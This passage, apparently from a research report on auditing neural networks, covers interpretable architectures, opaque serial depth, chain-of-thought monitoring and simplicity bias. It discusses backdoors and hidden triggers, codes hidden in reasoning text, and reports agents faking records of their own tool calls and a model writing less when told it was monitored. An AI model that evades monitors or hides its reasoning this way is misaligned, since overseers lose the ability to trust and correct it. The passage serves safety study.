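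An exception confined to one part would be a table entry that an auditor can see. If a layer reads two variables with ten values each, the table has 100 entries. An exception spread over many tables would be harder to find, for the same reason that an ensemble of tiny models can be hard to analyse. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but programmers have debuggers and decades of practice using them.

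The programs did about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size on tasks such as sorting short lists and picking out names in text. They fell behind as the lists got longer, because training with discrete choices is difficult. Nobody has shown that a capable general language model can work under these constraints.

Tracr, by David Lindner and colleagues (2023), compiles a human-written program into transformer weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that the result is readable because of the compiler, not because of anything the network learned. Tracr is useful for checking interpretability tools, but an auditor who already has the program has little need to read the weights.

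### Language models that use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from that list alone. An image classifier might have to identify a bird from "red wings" and "curved beak". If the list is short and the last step is a weighted sum, an auditor can read the whole decision rule. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that such models often lose accuracy because the list leaves out information the task needs. The loss can be small when the task is narrow. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its text classifiers matched and sometimes beat ordinary ones.

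Writing general text needs far more concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. They built a library of more than 33,000 named concepts, labelled over a trillion tokens of training text with them, and added a concept module just before the model's final step. The module splits the internal state h into three parts:

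h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of directions for the named concepts, u is a similar sum for a much larger set of unnamed concepts, and ε is the remainder. The final step is linear, so the score of each possible next token is exactly the sum of contributions from k, u and ε.

Guide Labs reports losing little by building its model to be inspected. The concept module takes up 4 percent of the parameters, and the model scored within about 10 percent of the average of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In tests at several sizes, adding concepts did not reduce performance more in larger models. On the company's own measures, interpretability improved with size.

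However, the module places very little restriction on what the model can compute. Since the remainder ε is defined as h − k − u, the three parts always add up to the original state, and the final step can compute anything it could have computed without the split. Guide Labs randomly drops ε during training, which discourages the model from relying on it but doesn't prevent it from doing so. A hidden behaviour could therefore pass through the unnamed concepts or the remainder. An auditor could see this happen on a particular output, which an ordinary model wouldn't allow, but would first need to find the trigger. Everything before the concept module is also an ordinary deep transformer, so the module can show that a concept was active but not why.

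The names may also be inaccurate. *Steerling-8B*, a forum post, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts don't drive its decisions. The exact split partly answers this objection, because the named concepts do contribute the stated amounts to each score. But it doesn't guarantee that a direction labelled "medical emergency" has that meaning in every context. In Madsen and colleagues' study, people rated how well labels fitted the words associated with each concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people, but the study covered typical words, not rare uses.

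Steerling-8B did poorly in an outside test on medical messages. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the model 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which needed urgent attention. It detected 51 of these. Among the cases written by physicians, the best of the main settings for adjusting hazard-related concepts fixed 17 of 85 missed emergencies but broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29, and the difference was not statistically significant. Basu and colleagues were testing whether adjusting concepts can correct errors, which is harder than detecting them. The version released at that time also had not been trained to follow instructions, according to Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models*. Even so, if changing the concepts that seem relevant does no better than changing random ones, an auditor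 shouldn't put much trust in the concepts' labels for this task.

### Constraints taken from a theory of the domain

The designs so far try to make a network's parts readable. In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* (2026), Kieval argues on philosophical grounds for a different kind of constraint, drawn from scientific knowledge about the subject.

Scientists can usually say what each part of a traditional model stands for. A term in a climate model might stand for heat that the ocean absorbs, and scientists can reason from the term to the ocean. They can read off a generic neural network's predictions, but its parts have no such assigned meanings. Kieval thinks knowledge built into the architecture can partly fill this gap. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its designers used the fact that distances between three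 points must obey the triangle inequality, which means that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. If the architecture fits what scientists know about the subject, they have some reason to believe that the network has learned real structure rather than an accident of the data.

This claim is weaker than it may appear. Kieval accepts that the network's internal representations remain largely inaccessible, and he calls the justification defeasible, meaning new evidence can overturn it. So the constraint gives scientists a reason to trust the network as a whole, but an auditor can't use it to work out what any unit means.

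The strongest reply is that theory isn't the only source of such trust. Years of accurate weather forecasts under varied conditions also justify some trust in a generic network. Kieval discusses a related view, drawn from the philosopher Mauricio Suárez, that any practice supporting sound inferences from a model to the world may be enough for the model to represent it. He worries that this makes "representation" an almost empty term. That matters to philosophers of science, but an engineer can accept the emptier term and still rely on the network's track record. AlphaFold's history provides mixed evidence. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, dropped the built-in treatment of rotations that AlphaFold2 had used to assemble structures and became more accurate, but it kept the operations based on triangles.

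An auditor can learn little about hidden behaviour from either a theory or a track record. AlphaFold2's triangle operations make consistent distances easier to learn but don't force them. Even a strict constraint would exclude only physically impossible answers, so a network could satisfy it and still give a wrong but possible shape for one particular protein. Domain constraints help an auditor most when the feared behaviour would break a known law.

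### The missing experiment

The direct way to measure auditability is to plant the same hidden behaviour in a constrained network and an ordinary one of equal ability, then compare how often auditors find it in each. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for BagNets, additive models, weight-sparse or activation-sparse transformers, Transformer Programs or Steerling-8B. Researchers have tested patch defences against attacks on finished networks, which is a different problem. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) uses "audit" to mean tracing a harmful output that somebody has already seen to concepts and training documents.

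In the closest work, from 2024, Songning Lai and colleagues planted backdoors in concept bottleneck image classifiers, using particular combinations of concepts as triggers. The classifiers remained accurate on ordinary images, so named concepts don't prevent a backdoor. But Lai's team didn't test whether auditors would find such a backdoor more easily than one in an ordinary network.

The method for such a comparison already exists. In 2025, Anthropic trained an ordinary language model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only send queries did not. Repeating this with sparse models should be feasible, since OpenAI has released its weight-sparse models and Korznikov and colleagues have released 35 models of different widths and sparsities, including dense ones. To show whether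 sparsity helps to expose more than careless attackers, the person who plants the behaviour would have to know about the constraint and try to get round it, for example by spreading the trigger over many units whose descriptions look harmless.

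## Does limited depth stop a transformer from reasoning out of sight?

The designs in the last section require extra computation or reduce accuracy, and an auditor still has to study their parts. Ordinary transformers already have a limitation that helps auditors. A language model produces each token by passing values through a fixed stack of layers, around 100 in the largest current models according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the stack provides, the model has to write down an intermediate result and continue from there. An auditor can read this written working, called the chain of thought, without seeing the weights, and AI companies use other models to monitor it for signs of misbehaviour.

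A plan that takes long reasoning should therefore leave a trace in the text. The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do in a single pass through its layers and on whether people can understand what it writes.

### Why long reasoning passes through text

While a transformer works on a token, information can move up from one layer to the next, and attention can carry it from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention in layer 20 uses only what the model had computed for the earlier tokens by the time it reached layer 20, so it never moves information back to a lower layer. Information gets back to a lower layer only when the model writes a token and reads it in again at layer 1. In a model with 100 layers, a chain of computation can therefore pass through at most 100 layers before it has to go through the text, even if the text is a million tokens long.

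The limit applies to sequential steps, not to the total amount of work. Suppose one of five cups in a row hides a ball, and a text lists 1,000 rearrangements of the cups. Following the ball move by move takes 1,000 sequential steps. But neighbouring moves can also be combined in pairs, which reduces the list to 500 moves, then 250, and to a single rearrangement after ten rounds. Ten rounds could fit into a stack of 100 layers. Longer lists need more rounds, though, so a long enough list will exceed any fixed stack if there is no better shortcut. A model that can write can more easily track the ball by noting its position after each move, which takes only one small step per note.

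Complexity theorists study such limits with Boolean circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the input length. Each gate in these circuits can check whether at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. In 2023, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that every problem a transformer of fixed depth can solve in one pass is in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that tracking the cups through lists of any length is not in TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

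The proof assumes that the number of bits in each of the model's values grows only with the logarithm of the text length. This is enough for an attention step to average evenly over n tokens, which requires numbers as small as 1/n. Some limit is necessary because a number with unlimited digits could store the whole text. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved in 2024 that if the number of bits stays fixed no matter how long the text is, one pass stays within AC⁰, a smaller class whose gates can't count. Circuits in AC⁰ can't determine whether a long list contains an odd number of ones.

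Writing out intermediate steps lifts these limits. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that a transformer can track the cups through any list if it may write a number of tokens proportional to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of tokens, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the steps add little to what the transformer can solve. These proofs slightly modify the way a standard transformer normalises its values. Li and colleagues gave a simple construction for fixed precision, in which the model's width grows with the logarithm of the input length. To imitate a circuit with T gates, the model writes T tokens, each recording the output of one gate.

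These theorems all fix the model and let the input grow without limit, so none of them proves that a specific task of realistic size is too hard for a 100-layer model to do in one pass. The universality theorem for transformers doesn't contradict them, because it lets the number of layers grow.

### Counting the steps

To get a number for a particular model, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, start by rewriting the network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as the ReLU to one number. All numbers have the same fixed precision. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output. Many circuits compute the same function, so the depth of a network f with parameters θ is that of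 the shallowest one:

Depth(f_θ) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of the length of P).

The minimum covers only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of parameters, because otherwise a huge lookup table would give every function a small depth.

The next step is to mark the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation between one readable point and the next.

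Brown-Cohen and colleagues' small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps because a gate can add only two at a time. The first step produces two sums, and the second adds them.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add | ReLU | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
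| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Whole network | | | | 9 |

If each hidden layer had 1,024 units instead of four, each sum would take ten steps and the total would rise from 9 to 25. Adding a third hidden layer of four units to the original network would raise the total from 9 to 13. Making the hidden layers 256 times wider therefore adds about as much depth as adding four more four-unit layers.

The same method gives much larger numbers for real models. For Google's Gemma 3 family, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated a depth of at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model and at most 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model, each at its maximum text length. Doubling the text length adds only 8 steps in the smaller model and 20 in the larger one.

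Other architectures allow far longer chains. A classical recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so a chain can run through the entire text. In continuous latent reasoning, as in Meta's COCONUT design, the model feeds its final internal state back into its first layer instead of choosing a word, so each reasoning step adds a full pass to the chain. If a model also had a persistent memory that stored activations from one conversation to the next, a chain could continue for as long as the model stayed in use.

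The table compares these designs. L is the number of layers, D the number of values per token, T the number of tokens and K the number of latent reasoning steps. The example uses L = 64, D = 4,096, T = 65,536 and K = 10,000, and leaves out constant factors.

| Architecture | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L × (log T + log D) | 1,792 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 787,200 |
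| Continuous latent reasoning | K × L × (log T + log D) | 17,920,000 |
| Persistent unreadable memory | No bound in terms of L, T and D | Unlimited |

These figures are upper bounds on what a model could do, not measurements of hidden reasoning. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so researchers calculate the depth of whatever circuit they can construct. For the smallest of these Gemma models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues found a depth of 4,490 by hand, while their automatic calculator gives 5,728. Even the exact minimum would not show what the model has learned to do with its steps.

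Loose bounds can also make comparisons between designs unreliable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, are probably shallower than dense ones. Their calculator gave bounds of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active parameters and 11,268 for the dense Gemma 3 with 12 billion. But in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) got the opposite order for the newer Gemma 4 family, with bounds of 21,235 for a mixture-of-experts model with 26 billion parameters and 13,750 for a dense one with 31 billion.

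### Which steps can people read?

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind adapted from that same mixture-of-experts model, has either 28.6 or 1.1 times the original's opaque serial depth, depending on this choice.

DiffusionGemma fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a weighted average of the representations of all the tokens it is considering there. If people can't read these averages, the chain runs through all 48 revisions and the bound is 608,016. If they can, the chain ends at every revision and the bound is 23,571. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger bound normally falls to about a third of that figure.

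Engels and colleagues tested whether the numbers passed between revisions carry information beyond a few candidate words. At each position, they kept the information about tokens with a probability above 3 percent and flattened the rest. Performance on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks did not fall. When the model answered 800 ordinary prompts, more than 85 percent of the tokens they kept, even in the first revisions, were the final token at that position or a nearby one, or were similar in meaning to one of these. Most of what passes between revisions therefore seems to be guesses about the answer.

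However, the remaining tokens could matter, and the model can use a candidate word in its reasoning without leaving it in the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to work out the next numbers, and then replaced it, so the final answer didn't show that step. In a standard set of tests, a monitor that read the final text still did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on Gemma 4. But many of those answers spanned several blocks, which the model writes in order like an ordinary transformer. Engels and colleagues also warn that the result depends on how this model was built and trained, and that heavy reinforcement learning (training by reward) could make the intermediate states harder to interpret.

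Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, take a stricter view of such states. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, count a step as readable only if it meets these conditions:

- The model first learned to produce the outputs at that step by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Later changes have not added new kinds of output, such as invented symbols or blends of several words.
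- Nobody has modified the model to treat the outputs as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own activations.
- Training does not pass gradients backwards through the step, as if the words were just another adjustable layer.

DiffusionGemma's lists of numbers fail this standard, so Sheffield and colleagues assign the model a high depth despite the evidence that people can mostly decode the lists. They doubt that tools for decoding internal states will keep working as models grow. They also want a measure that a company can calculate before training, from the planned architecture and training method alone. Because it is available that early, their measure is more useful for deciding what to build. For an auditor with a finished model, Engels and colleagues' experiments are better evidence, because they test what the model actually passes on.

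Redwood's circuits also allow more powerful gates, each of which can apply any function to two 32-bit values. For a standard transformer with L layers, width d and a text of n tokens, the depth is roughly

L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ n + 17),

with both logarithms rounded up. A detailed calculation for the smallest Gemma 3 model in the earlier comparison gives at most 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' figure. A depth therefore means little unless we know how somebody calculated it, and Redwood recommends that companies with secret architectures report theirs as a multiple of a public model's.

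Across open-weight models, which anyone can download, depth closely follows the number of layers. None of these models that reason in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to rise by about 22 percent a year, doubling every three to four years. Switching to designs that carry an unreadable state from token to token could increase depth by far more at once.

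Some recurrent designs add only a moderate amount of depth. Mamba normally updates an internal state one token at a time, but an equivalent calculation can process the tokens in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's. Kimi-K3 uses a related method and is also somewhat deeper than one would expect from its number of layers.

The measure can overstate the danger. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth for its type, largely because each of its 61 layers runs a normalisation procedure of depth 100 twice, adding 12,200 steps in total. But each run handles only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't be doing any reasoning of its own. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

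Measured depth can also understate the danger. A chain of thought that has drifted into gibberish during ordinary training still counts as readable, because nobody can predict such drift from the architecture. If agents that already reason in unreadable states also start exchanging those states, the depth may barely change even though far more computation is hidden.

### Fewer weights, longer chains

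Parameter sharing shrinks the hypothesis space and can make a network easier to audit. But in looped models, which share weights across layers, it can make hidden reasoning harder to audit.

Jonas Geiping and colleagues released Huginn, a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, in 2025. It stores eight layers: two at the start, four in a block that repeats, and two at the end. With 32 loops, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. A model with 132 separate layers of the same size would need more than 16 times as many layer weights, so Huginn's storage ceiling on capacity is much lower than that model's. At a width of about 5,000 and a text length of 4,096 tokens, Redwood's formula gives 81 steps per layer.

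| Loops | Layers stored | Layers computed | Approximate opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 650 |
| 32 | 8 | 132 | 10,700 |
| 64 | 8 | 260 | 21,100 |

With 64 loops, this small model would be deeper than any of the open-weight models Sheffield and colleagues examined that reason in text.

The extra depth comes from running the block again, not from sharing weights. Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, points out that reused layers add hidden computation just as ordinary layers do. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026) suggests that a 32-layer model that loops twice may even be slightly easier to monitor than one with 64 separate layers, because shared weights limit what it can compute. But an ordinary transformer's depth is fixed after training, whereas a developer can sometimes increase the number of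 loops later. Huginn was only rarely run with 64 loops in training, yet it can use them. An auditor therefore has to check how a company runs a looped model as well as how the company built it.

Some versions also break the rule that information never moves back down. A transformer stores results for each token so that later tokens can attend to them, and a looped model can save memory by overwriting these results. If it runs eight loops per token but has only four storage slots, the fifth loop overwrites what the first one stored. The next token's first loop then reads the result of the previous token's fifth, so a chain of reasoning can gain about five loops with every token. Over 1,000 tokens it could run through 5,000 loops without passing through the text, although no single token gets more than eight. Sheffield and colleagues note that the depth of such a model grows in proportion to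 the number of tokens, as in a classical recurrent network.

Looped models became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had used the technique in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded in a post on X, quoted in the forum post on Astra, that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...* that OpenAI researchers also said they had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

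Pachocki's statement rules out a huge jump if OpenAI counts depth in the way that matters here. It doesn't give a number of loops or specify whether the depth is for one token or for a whole response. Outsiders can't turn it into a figure either, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. At the usual rate of growth, even a doubling would take three to four years.

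Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of Redwood's measure, asked whether Astra has a setting that OpenAI could easily increase later. Several safety experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

It isn't clear that they would gain much by doing so. Kahn cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 percent less computing power. But an AI-written literature summary in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* found that larger looped models have used fewer loops. Huginn averaged 32 in training, the later Ouro used four, and Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model from July 2026, uses two. If two to four loops remain the most efficient choice, looping will add only moderately to opaque depth.

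### How much reasoning does harm require?

A limit on depth helps only against behaviour that needs more steps than the limit allows, and a hidden trigger needs very few. The detector of grey windows from earlier in this report responds to one window in 5 × 10²¹. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues count depth, one step gives each pixel's distance from its target shade, four steps add up the nine distances, and a final step compares the sum with the threshold. The total depth is six, while the bound for even the smallest Gemma 3 model they examined is 4,490. No practical limit on depth would prevent a language model from recognising a password and switching to a harmful response it had already learned.

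Working out a new plan should take longer. Sheffield and colleagues give examples such as secretly launching an unauthorised copy of a model, or behaving well in training to gain power later. They expect a model to need many successive steps to develop such a strategy, so a shallow model would have to write out much of its reasoning as text.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, doubts that present limits are low enough to guarantee this. In a comment quoted in the forum post on Astra, he says experts on circuit complexity told him that a depth limit is useful only if it is very low. A limit in the hundreds (of layers, on the post's reading) would in his view be a "fake bound". The cups illustrate his point, since ten rounds are enough for 1,000 moves. Many tasks that people do step by step may have similar shortcuts, and researchers can't rule them out for a circuit thousands of steps deep.

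Recent events also suggest that evading oversight takes less hidden reasoning than researchers had assumed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, and some of them faked records of their own tool calls (the commands a model sends to other software). An agent that can do this only has to think of the trick out of sight, not a complete plan, because the trick could then give it room for more unmonitored reasoning. The forum post's author informally guesses that twice GPT-4's depth is too little to produce a robust strategy of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be enough. The author also makes a rough, informal estimate that a model would need six to eight times as many layers to double its ability to evade monitors in one set of sabotage tests.

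Models are also getting better at working without written reasoning. One measure is the length, in human working time, of the tasks a model can complete without a chain of thought. According to the forum post, whose author worked on such a study, this length doubles with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If that held for Astra, doubling its depth would make the tasks it could complete about six times as long. But the study had several confounders, and the author expects extra loops to help less than extra layers.

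Some of the improvement doesn't require more depth. Engels and colleagues cite findings that recent models increasingly combine several facts in a single pass, and do better at mathematics when they can produce meaningless filler tokens before answering. Filler lets a model do more computation in parallel, although the longest chain of sequential steps still has the same number of layers. A model's hidden abilities can therefore grow while its opaque serial depth stays constant.

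### Can auditors trust what a model writes?

The limit on depth is a hard constraint, because the architecture forces any longer chain of computation to pass through the text. Whether the text means what it appears to mean depends on training, which imposes at most a soft preference. Each token from a model with a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, like Gemma 3, can carry up to 18 bits, so a harmless-looking passage of 1,000 tokens could in principle carry up to 18,000 bits in a private code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that transformers can support codes that no practical test would detect, and expect that deliberate training could eventually produce them.

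There is some evidence that ordinary training has not taught models to hide reasoning in their text. In stress tests that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite, models that had to reason in text to succeed at a task struggled to do so without alerting a monitor. Paraphrasing the reasoning should destroy a code hidden in the choice of words. Sheffield and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic trained a base model on the reasoning of its more advanced Mythos model. The base model did about equally well whether it learned from the original text or from a paraphrase. This makes it less likely that Mythos relies on a private code for most of its work, but the experiment wouldn't reveal a code used only rarely.

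Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading chains of thought was one of the few ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

The latest measurements are less encouraging. OpenAI tested how well its models could follow instructions to change the way they reason, because a model with more control over its chain of thought could more easily keep things out of it. According to the Financial Express article *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 60.9 percent of cases for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that it was being monitored.

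*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than an earlier model at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. It is unclear how much of this decline in monitorability is due to Astra's architecture. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth could be a significant cause. Pachocki agrees that chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but attributes the trend to causes other than changes in architecture. If he is right, keeping models shallow won't be enough to reverse it.

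At its highest reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra completed some of the simulated attacks with only tool calls and no chain of thought. A tool call is also text that the model writes and can read back, so the limit on depth still applied. But a model can work through a problem in its tool calls, for instance in the comments of a program, and a monitor that reads only the chain of thought would miss that reasoning.

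## Does training favour functions without hidden behaviours?

A transformer's limited depth excludes some functions. Among the functions an architecture allows, training produces some far more often than others. Auditors can't rule out every hidden trigger by testing, but they could worry less if training almost never produced one by accident. The main reason to hope for this is that neural networks tend to compute simple functions, and a function with a hidden exception is more complicated than the same function without it.

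### What random parameters compute

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, measured this tendency without training a network. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. The seven inputs can be set in 128 ways, so there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions, and the network can compute almost all of them. Valle Pérez and colleagues set the parameters at random, up to ten billion times, and counted how often each function came up.

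Some functions came up repeatedly in the ten billion draws. If all the functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(89r), so the most common one accounted for about 1 percent of draws. If the formula holds all the way down the ranking, the rarest functions are about 39 orders of magnitude less likely than the most common one.

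The common functions were all simple, meaning that a standard compression method could greatly shorten the list of each function's 128 outputs. When a random convolutional network labelled 1,000 photographs, simpler labellings were also more likely.

The complexity K of a function is the length in bits of its shortest description. Nobody can compute K in general, so researchers use compression to estimate it. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that in networks with a strong preference for simplicity, the probability of a function falls roughly as 2^−K, halving with each extra bit.

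Random parameters favour simple functions only just strongly enough to offset the greater number of complex ones. Each extra bit of complexity K roughly halves the probability of a given function but doubles the number of functions, so the total probability is about the same at every complexity. If the probability of each function fell only as 2^−0.9K, functions of 100 bits would be 32 times as likely in total as functions of 50 bits.

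Mingard and colleagues tested what happens when the preference for simple functions is weaker. They used deep networks with the tanh activation function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. Larger starting weights weaken the preference in these networks. They trained the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. 2⁶⁴ functions fit all 64 training labels, and one picked at random from these does no better than guessing on the other inputs. With small starting weights, the trained network predicted simple targets well. With large starting weights it did much worse, even though the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function.

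Gradient descent did not make up for the weaker preference for simple functions. Mingard and colleagues could use the distribution of random networks, together with how well functions of each complexity fitted the data, to predict how complex the trained functions would be. When the preference was strong, the most common trained function was simpler than the target. Training therefore tended to leave out exceptions that weren't in the data, as an auditor would want.

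### Which designs prefer simple functions

*Neural Redshift* (Teney, Hartmann and colleagues, 2024) compared untrained networks with different components. It measured the complexity of the functions they computed in several ways, such as how rapidly the output changes as the input moves across a grid. Nearly all random ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. In networks with tanh or sine activations, complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size.

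Residual connections also favour simplicity, and so does layer normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer to a standard average and spread. Multiplying internal values by one another, as attention does, favours complexity. A wider network has more capacity but about the same bias towards simple or complex functions.

Transformers combine components of both kinds. Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from versions of GPT-2, an early language model, with random weights. The sequences were fairly repetitive and easy to compress. Replacing the model's usual activation function with ReLU made the sequences simpler, while using tanh or sine made them more complex.

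A preference for simplicity can also cause a hidden behaviour. In another experiment, each image showed a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and either one was enough to predict the training label. Networks with the strongest preference for simple functions relied on the colour, while those with an intermediate preference were better at learning the digit. An auditor would see correct answers from both on images like those in training. The networks that rely on colour fail only when the colour and the digit disagree.

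How strong the preference for simplicity should be depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) searched for better activation functions and found that ReLU was already close to the best choice for classifying images. On several other tasks, activation functions that favour more complexity did better.

### Does the preference come from architecture or gradient descent?

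An auditor can measure the preference before training if it comes from the architecture, but if it comes from gradient descent, it may change with the starting weights, the step size or the amount of data.

In 2022, Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues tried to separate the effect of architecture from that of gradient descent using a method called Guess and Check. It draws parameters at random until a network fits every training example, without using gradient descent. They reported that these networks did about as well on new images as trained networks with a similar training loss, and concluded that architecture matters most.

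*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (Peleg and Hein, 2024) found a flaw in this comparison. Chiang's team had started gradient descent from unusually large weights, which made it stop improving early. Peleg and Hein repeated the test with 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7. From the large weights, gradient descent reached 83.6 percent accuracy on new images, compared with 82.8 percent for random sampling. From standard starting weights, it reached 96.3 percent, while random sampling stayed about the same.

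In the same study, wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with random sampling, so the benefit of width came from training. Deeper networks did worse with both, which suggests the architecture was the cause. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that, in a simplified model whose layers are matrices, random sampling gets worse with width and better with depth. The effect of depth therefore seems to vary with the setting.

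Guess and Check is practical only with a few dozen examples, because random networks almost never fit more. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples with a random walk that avoids results it has already visited often, which lets it find very rare networks. The study used networks whose weights are all +1 or −1 and estimated, among those that fit the training images, how many reach each level of accuracy on new images. Across three architectures and two image collections, the advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 600 images.

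This helps reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, which used much more data and found that typical networks that fit the data often did as well as trained ones. The architecture may therefore account for more of a network's accuracy as the data grows, although 600 small images are still very few. All these studies measure average accuracy, so they provide little evidence about rare triggers.

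### When training can choose local connections

Training can also encourage local connections without the architecture requiring them. Neyshabur tried to make a fully connected network learn local connections by shrinking all the weights a little at each training step and setting the smallest to zero. Most of the surviving weights in the first layer formed small local patches, and the network classified about 85 percent of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, close to the 86.1 percent for the network with built-in local connections.

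In 2019, Stéphane d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a convolutional network for a while, copied it into a fully connected network that computed the same function, and continued training with every weight free to change. The network stayed close to the convolutional solution and did better than a fully connected network trained from scratch. When they converted the network at an intermediate point in training, it sometimes also did better than the original convolutional network.

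Training can therefore find local connections, or mostly keep them once they exist, but an auditor still has to check whether the remaining weights from distant pixels can change a decision.

Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how locality changes which solutions gradient descent tends to find in *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?* With step size η, gradient descent can settle only where the curvature of the error is at most about 2/η, since otherwise each step overshoots. In two-layer ReLU networks, this limits how large a unit's weights can be, and the limit is stricter for units that respond to more of the small windows, or patches, in the training images.

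Locality makes the limit more effective because small patches of photographs look alike. In CIFAR-10, a 3 by 3 colour patch has 27 values, but three directions account for 90 percent of the variation. Whole images have 3,072 values and need more than 100 directions to account for the same share. A single unit can't easily pick out a few patches from a dense cluster. When Liang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on images with noisy labels, the fully connected network fitted the noise, while the one with 3 by 3 windows mostly didn't. The effect doesn't require weight sharing, since they proved a similar result without it.

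However, a trigger detector escapes the limit because its penalty shrinks at least as fast as the square of the share of patches that activate it. A unit that responds to one patch in a million can therefore have a penalty about ten billion times smaller than one that responds to one in ten. Liang and colleagues also proved that a network can memorise every label and still satisfy the curvature rule if each example contains a patch that one unit can isolate.

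A unit that responds to no training patch has a penalty of zero. Nothing in training pushes gradient descent to build such a unit, but the curvature rule doesn't remove one that is already there.

### What does a hidden switch cost?

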